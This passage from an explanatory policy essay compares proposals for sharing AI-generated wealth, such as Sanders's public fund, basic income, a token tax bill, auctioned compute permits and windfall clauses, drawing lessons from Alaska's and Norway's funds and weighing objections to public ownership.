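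Like Milanovic, they would stop people from selling their holdings, and also stop anyone from accumulating other people's. These restrictions would protect the holdings but take away some of the control that ownership normally brings. A person who can't sell shares or borrow against them can't use them to start a business or move to another country. But the income would be relatively hard to take away, because a government would have to confiscate property from millions of named owners, which is much more conspicuous than leaving a dividend out of the budget.

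### Basic income, token taxes and company promises

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts that lasting job losses may be intrinsic to AI. He suggests paying many people a long-term income if demand for labour falls permanently. This could be a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He gives no tax rates. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, nearly 12 times as much as Sanders's dividend.

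Growiec and colleagues report that basic income experiments have generally found only small reductions in work, along with improvements in wellbeing, though no country has adopted a permanent scheme. After full automation, the usual worry that people would stop working would hardly matter, and the recipients' lack of leverage would be the greater problem.

Anthropic's timetable makes this problem worse. At around 5 percent unemployment, the company proposes training grants, wage insurance (which makes up part of the loss when someone takes a lower-paid job) and the wider capital accounts. At 10 percent, it prioritizes larger unemployment benefits. It proposes basic income, public wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. By then, workers may have lost their leverage. It still makes sense to wait before spending trillions on a problem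 that may not arrive, but a law could create the fund now and enlarge it automatically, as with a capital tax.

Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill in August 2026 that does have an automatic trigger. It would tax large AI companies on the tokens they process, the small units of data that AI models read and write. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill tracker's summary, explains that when unemployment is 5 percent or less, a company would owe the higher of 2 percent of the value of its tokens and 3 percent of its revenue from AI services. The rates would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as child care, housing and health, with most of the work done by people. By late August the bill had four sponsors and had not come to a vote.

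Computer scientist Serena Booth, quoted by Representative Greg Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), argues that the tax will raise little if fears of mass job losses are wrong, and that the country will need it if they are right. That is a good argument for a trigger, but not for these rates. Ten million jobs at $60,000 each would cost $600 billion a year. Raising that much would require $20 trillion of taxable AI revenue at a 3 percent rate, and $2 trillion even at 30 percent. The trigger could also respond too weakly, because the official labor statistic it uses doesn't count people who have stopped wanting a job.

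A token tax would also eventually become irrelevant if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, most income goes to the owners of chips and robots rather than software. They prefer measures that apply to the hardware. Under one such measure, from the scenario *AI 2040*, governments would cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find the charge harder to evade because they would pay it before building anything. The cap would also give voters some influence over the pace of automation, provided they still controlled the government that set it.

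A company can also sign a windfall clause, which commits it in advance to share extraordinary profits. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company has promised to give away a fifth of any profits above 1 percent of that, or $1.2 trillion. If it earned $2.2 trillion, it would owe $200 billion, about $25 for each person alive. Such a promise costs little to make, because most companies never expect to earn that much, and the money can go to people in countries with no AI industry to tax. No leading AI company is known to have signed one.

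Such promises probably would not hold. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything more going to its non-profit parent. The company removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor's returns came near it, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26 percent. That stake may become very valuable, but the episode shows that a company can renegotiate a promise as the expected profits grow. A windfall clause would be more reliable if outsiders could enforce it in court.

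| Measure | Money | Ownership | A say in AI companies | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Small at first | Collective | Through a commission | Congress |
| 5% gift of stock | Tiny | Collective or individual | Almost none | Depends on who holds the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Grows with capital | Individual | Only if holders can vote | A government willing to confiscate |
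| Basic income | Potentially large | None | None | The legislature |
| Token tax for public jobs | Wages for those hired | None | None | The legislature |
| Auctioned permits | Potentially large | None | Through the cap | The governments that set the cap |
| Windfall clause | None unless profits are enormous | None | None | The company, unless a court enforces it |

### What Alaska and Norway show

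Alaska's constitution protects the capital in its oil fund but not the dividend. The state must put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the fund, and may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Legislators can spend the earnings with a simple majority vote. In recent years they have drawn about 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or roughly $5,000 for each resident, and used most of it to run the state. The dividend was only $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's bill would have the same weakness, because his dividend would compete with everything else Congress wanted to pay for.

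Norway uses its fund to support the government's budget and pays no dividend. A guideline limits spending to about 3 percent of the fund's value a year. No constitutional rule enforces the guideline, so the capital is safe mainly because the political parties agree to follow it. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. If the government paid out 3 percent of that in cash, everyone would receive about $10,500 a year, so even the world's most successful example could not replace wages.

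Norway's central bank manages the country's fund and votes its shares, but the fund invests only abroad and generally can't hold more than 10 percent of a company's votes. These limits keep politicians from using the fund to run Norwegian businesses, and its thousands of holdings protect it if one industry collapses. Sanders wants a fund with half the votes in a few companies in one industry. That would give the public much more power over AI, but a slump in AI shares could wipe out most of the dividend. His office points out that the companies would bear such losses rather than the government. That would protect the government's budget, but not households that had come to rely on the dividend.

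In comments reported by Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. This is a moral claim that many people will find fair, though investors who paid for the chips will dispute it. Byrne's approach avoids much of this argument because the state would receive shares in exchange for something it supplied.

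### Keeping human work valuable

Another approach is to steer technology towards tools that assist workers, so that people keep their wages and don't need another source of income. This does more to preserve workers' leverage than any of the other measures. It can work as long as some essential tasks still require people, because labour then keeps a share of income however productive AI becomes.

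Governments can discourage companies from replacing workers by changing what they pay for people and machines. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Bill Gates's argument that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". For example, American employers pay a 7.65 percent payroll tax on most wages but not on computing. Amodei favours tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs. A bill in Congress would cover 30 percent of the cost of training workers to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year. Senate Democrats have proposed ending a rule that lets companies deduct the whole cost of data-centre equipment at once. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) reports the Tax Foundation's warning that this change could push data centres abroad.

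Such incentives could make a large difference while people and machines cost about the same, but they can't be sustained under full automation. Suppose that AI can do a job alone for $5 an hour, while a person using AI costs $30 for the same output. To keep the person employed, the government would have to cover the $25 difference, or $45,000 for a year of 1,800 hours. For 160 million workers, this would cost $7.2 trillion a year, enough to pay each of them $45,000 without requiring them to work. A strike would also save the government money, so the workers would have no leverage.

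A country could instead reserve some jobs for people by law, such as judging or teaching. Those jobs would last as long as voters wanted them and competition from other countries didn't make them too expensive. But people would have those jobs because the law required it, rather than because employers needed them. Steering the development of technology is most useful for giving people time to acquire capital and protect their political rights.

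### Objections to public ownership

DeHaven's main objection is that a government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. This is already a practical problem, because when the talks about a government stake in OpenAI became public, the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. A government that owned 5 percent would make money from approving the release. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want public stakes partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that Sanders's plan would give the government an incentive never to let the companies fail.

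Sanders's bill would forbid the fund to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still bail them out by other means, and voters who received AI dividends might demand it. They might also oppose safety rules that reduced the dividend. Investing the fund across the whole economy would weaken these incentives, because a rule that hurt one AI company would hardly affect the fund as a whole. But the public would then have less influence over AI. A country that wanted both income and influence could buy a broad fund and control AI companies through regulation, which does not require owning them.

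Public ownership could also concentrate power. If the government held half the votes in every major AI company, a president who wanted to spy on opponents or stay in office would be tempted to use them. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook the "civic dividends". Those benefits depend on citizens being able to remove whoever votes the shares. Private owners can abuse the same power, and voters can't remove them. But a government already commands the police and the army, so giving it control of the AI companies too could be more dangerous than leaving them with several private owners. Giving citizens individual accounts with their own votes would reduce this danger, although most small shareholders don't vote.

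The other common objection is that people will invest less if the state may take half of what they build. Suppose investors can put $600 million into a company with a 10 percent chance of being worth $10 billion and a 90 percent chance of being worth nothing. On average they would get back $1 billion, so the investment is attractive. If they expect to lose half the stock, the average falls to $500 million, less than they put in, and they would not invest. A one-time tax would not affect investments people had already made. But Sanders's 90-day deadline also applies to companies that become large enough later, so founders would probably expect to pay it too. They might also fear that the tax would be repeated.

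A gradual transfer would do less damage. If companies gave the public new shares equal to 1 percent of their stock every year, the public would own about a quarter after 30 years and half after 70, while an investor who expected a 15 percent return would still get nearly 14. But opponents would have decades to stop it. In the 1970s, Swedish unions proposed that large companies issue new shares each year to funds run by employees. Business owners protested in huge numbers, the government set up a much weaker version in 1984, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election. Few Swedes held shares from the funds in their own names, so most had little personal property to defend.
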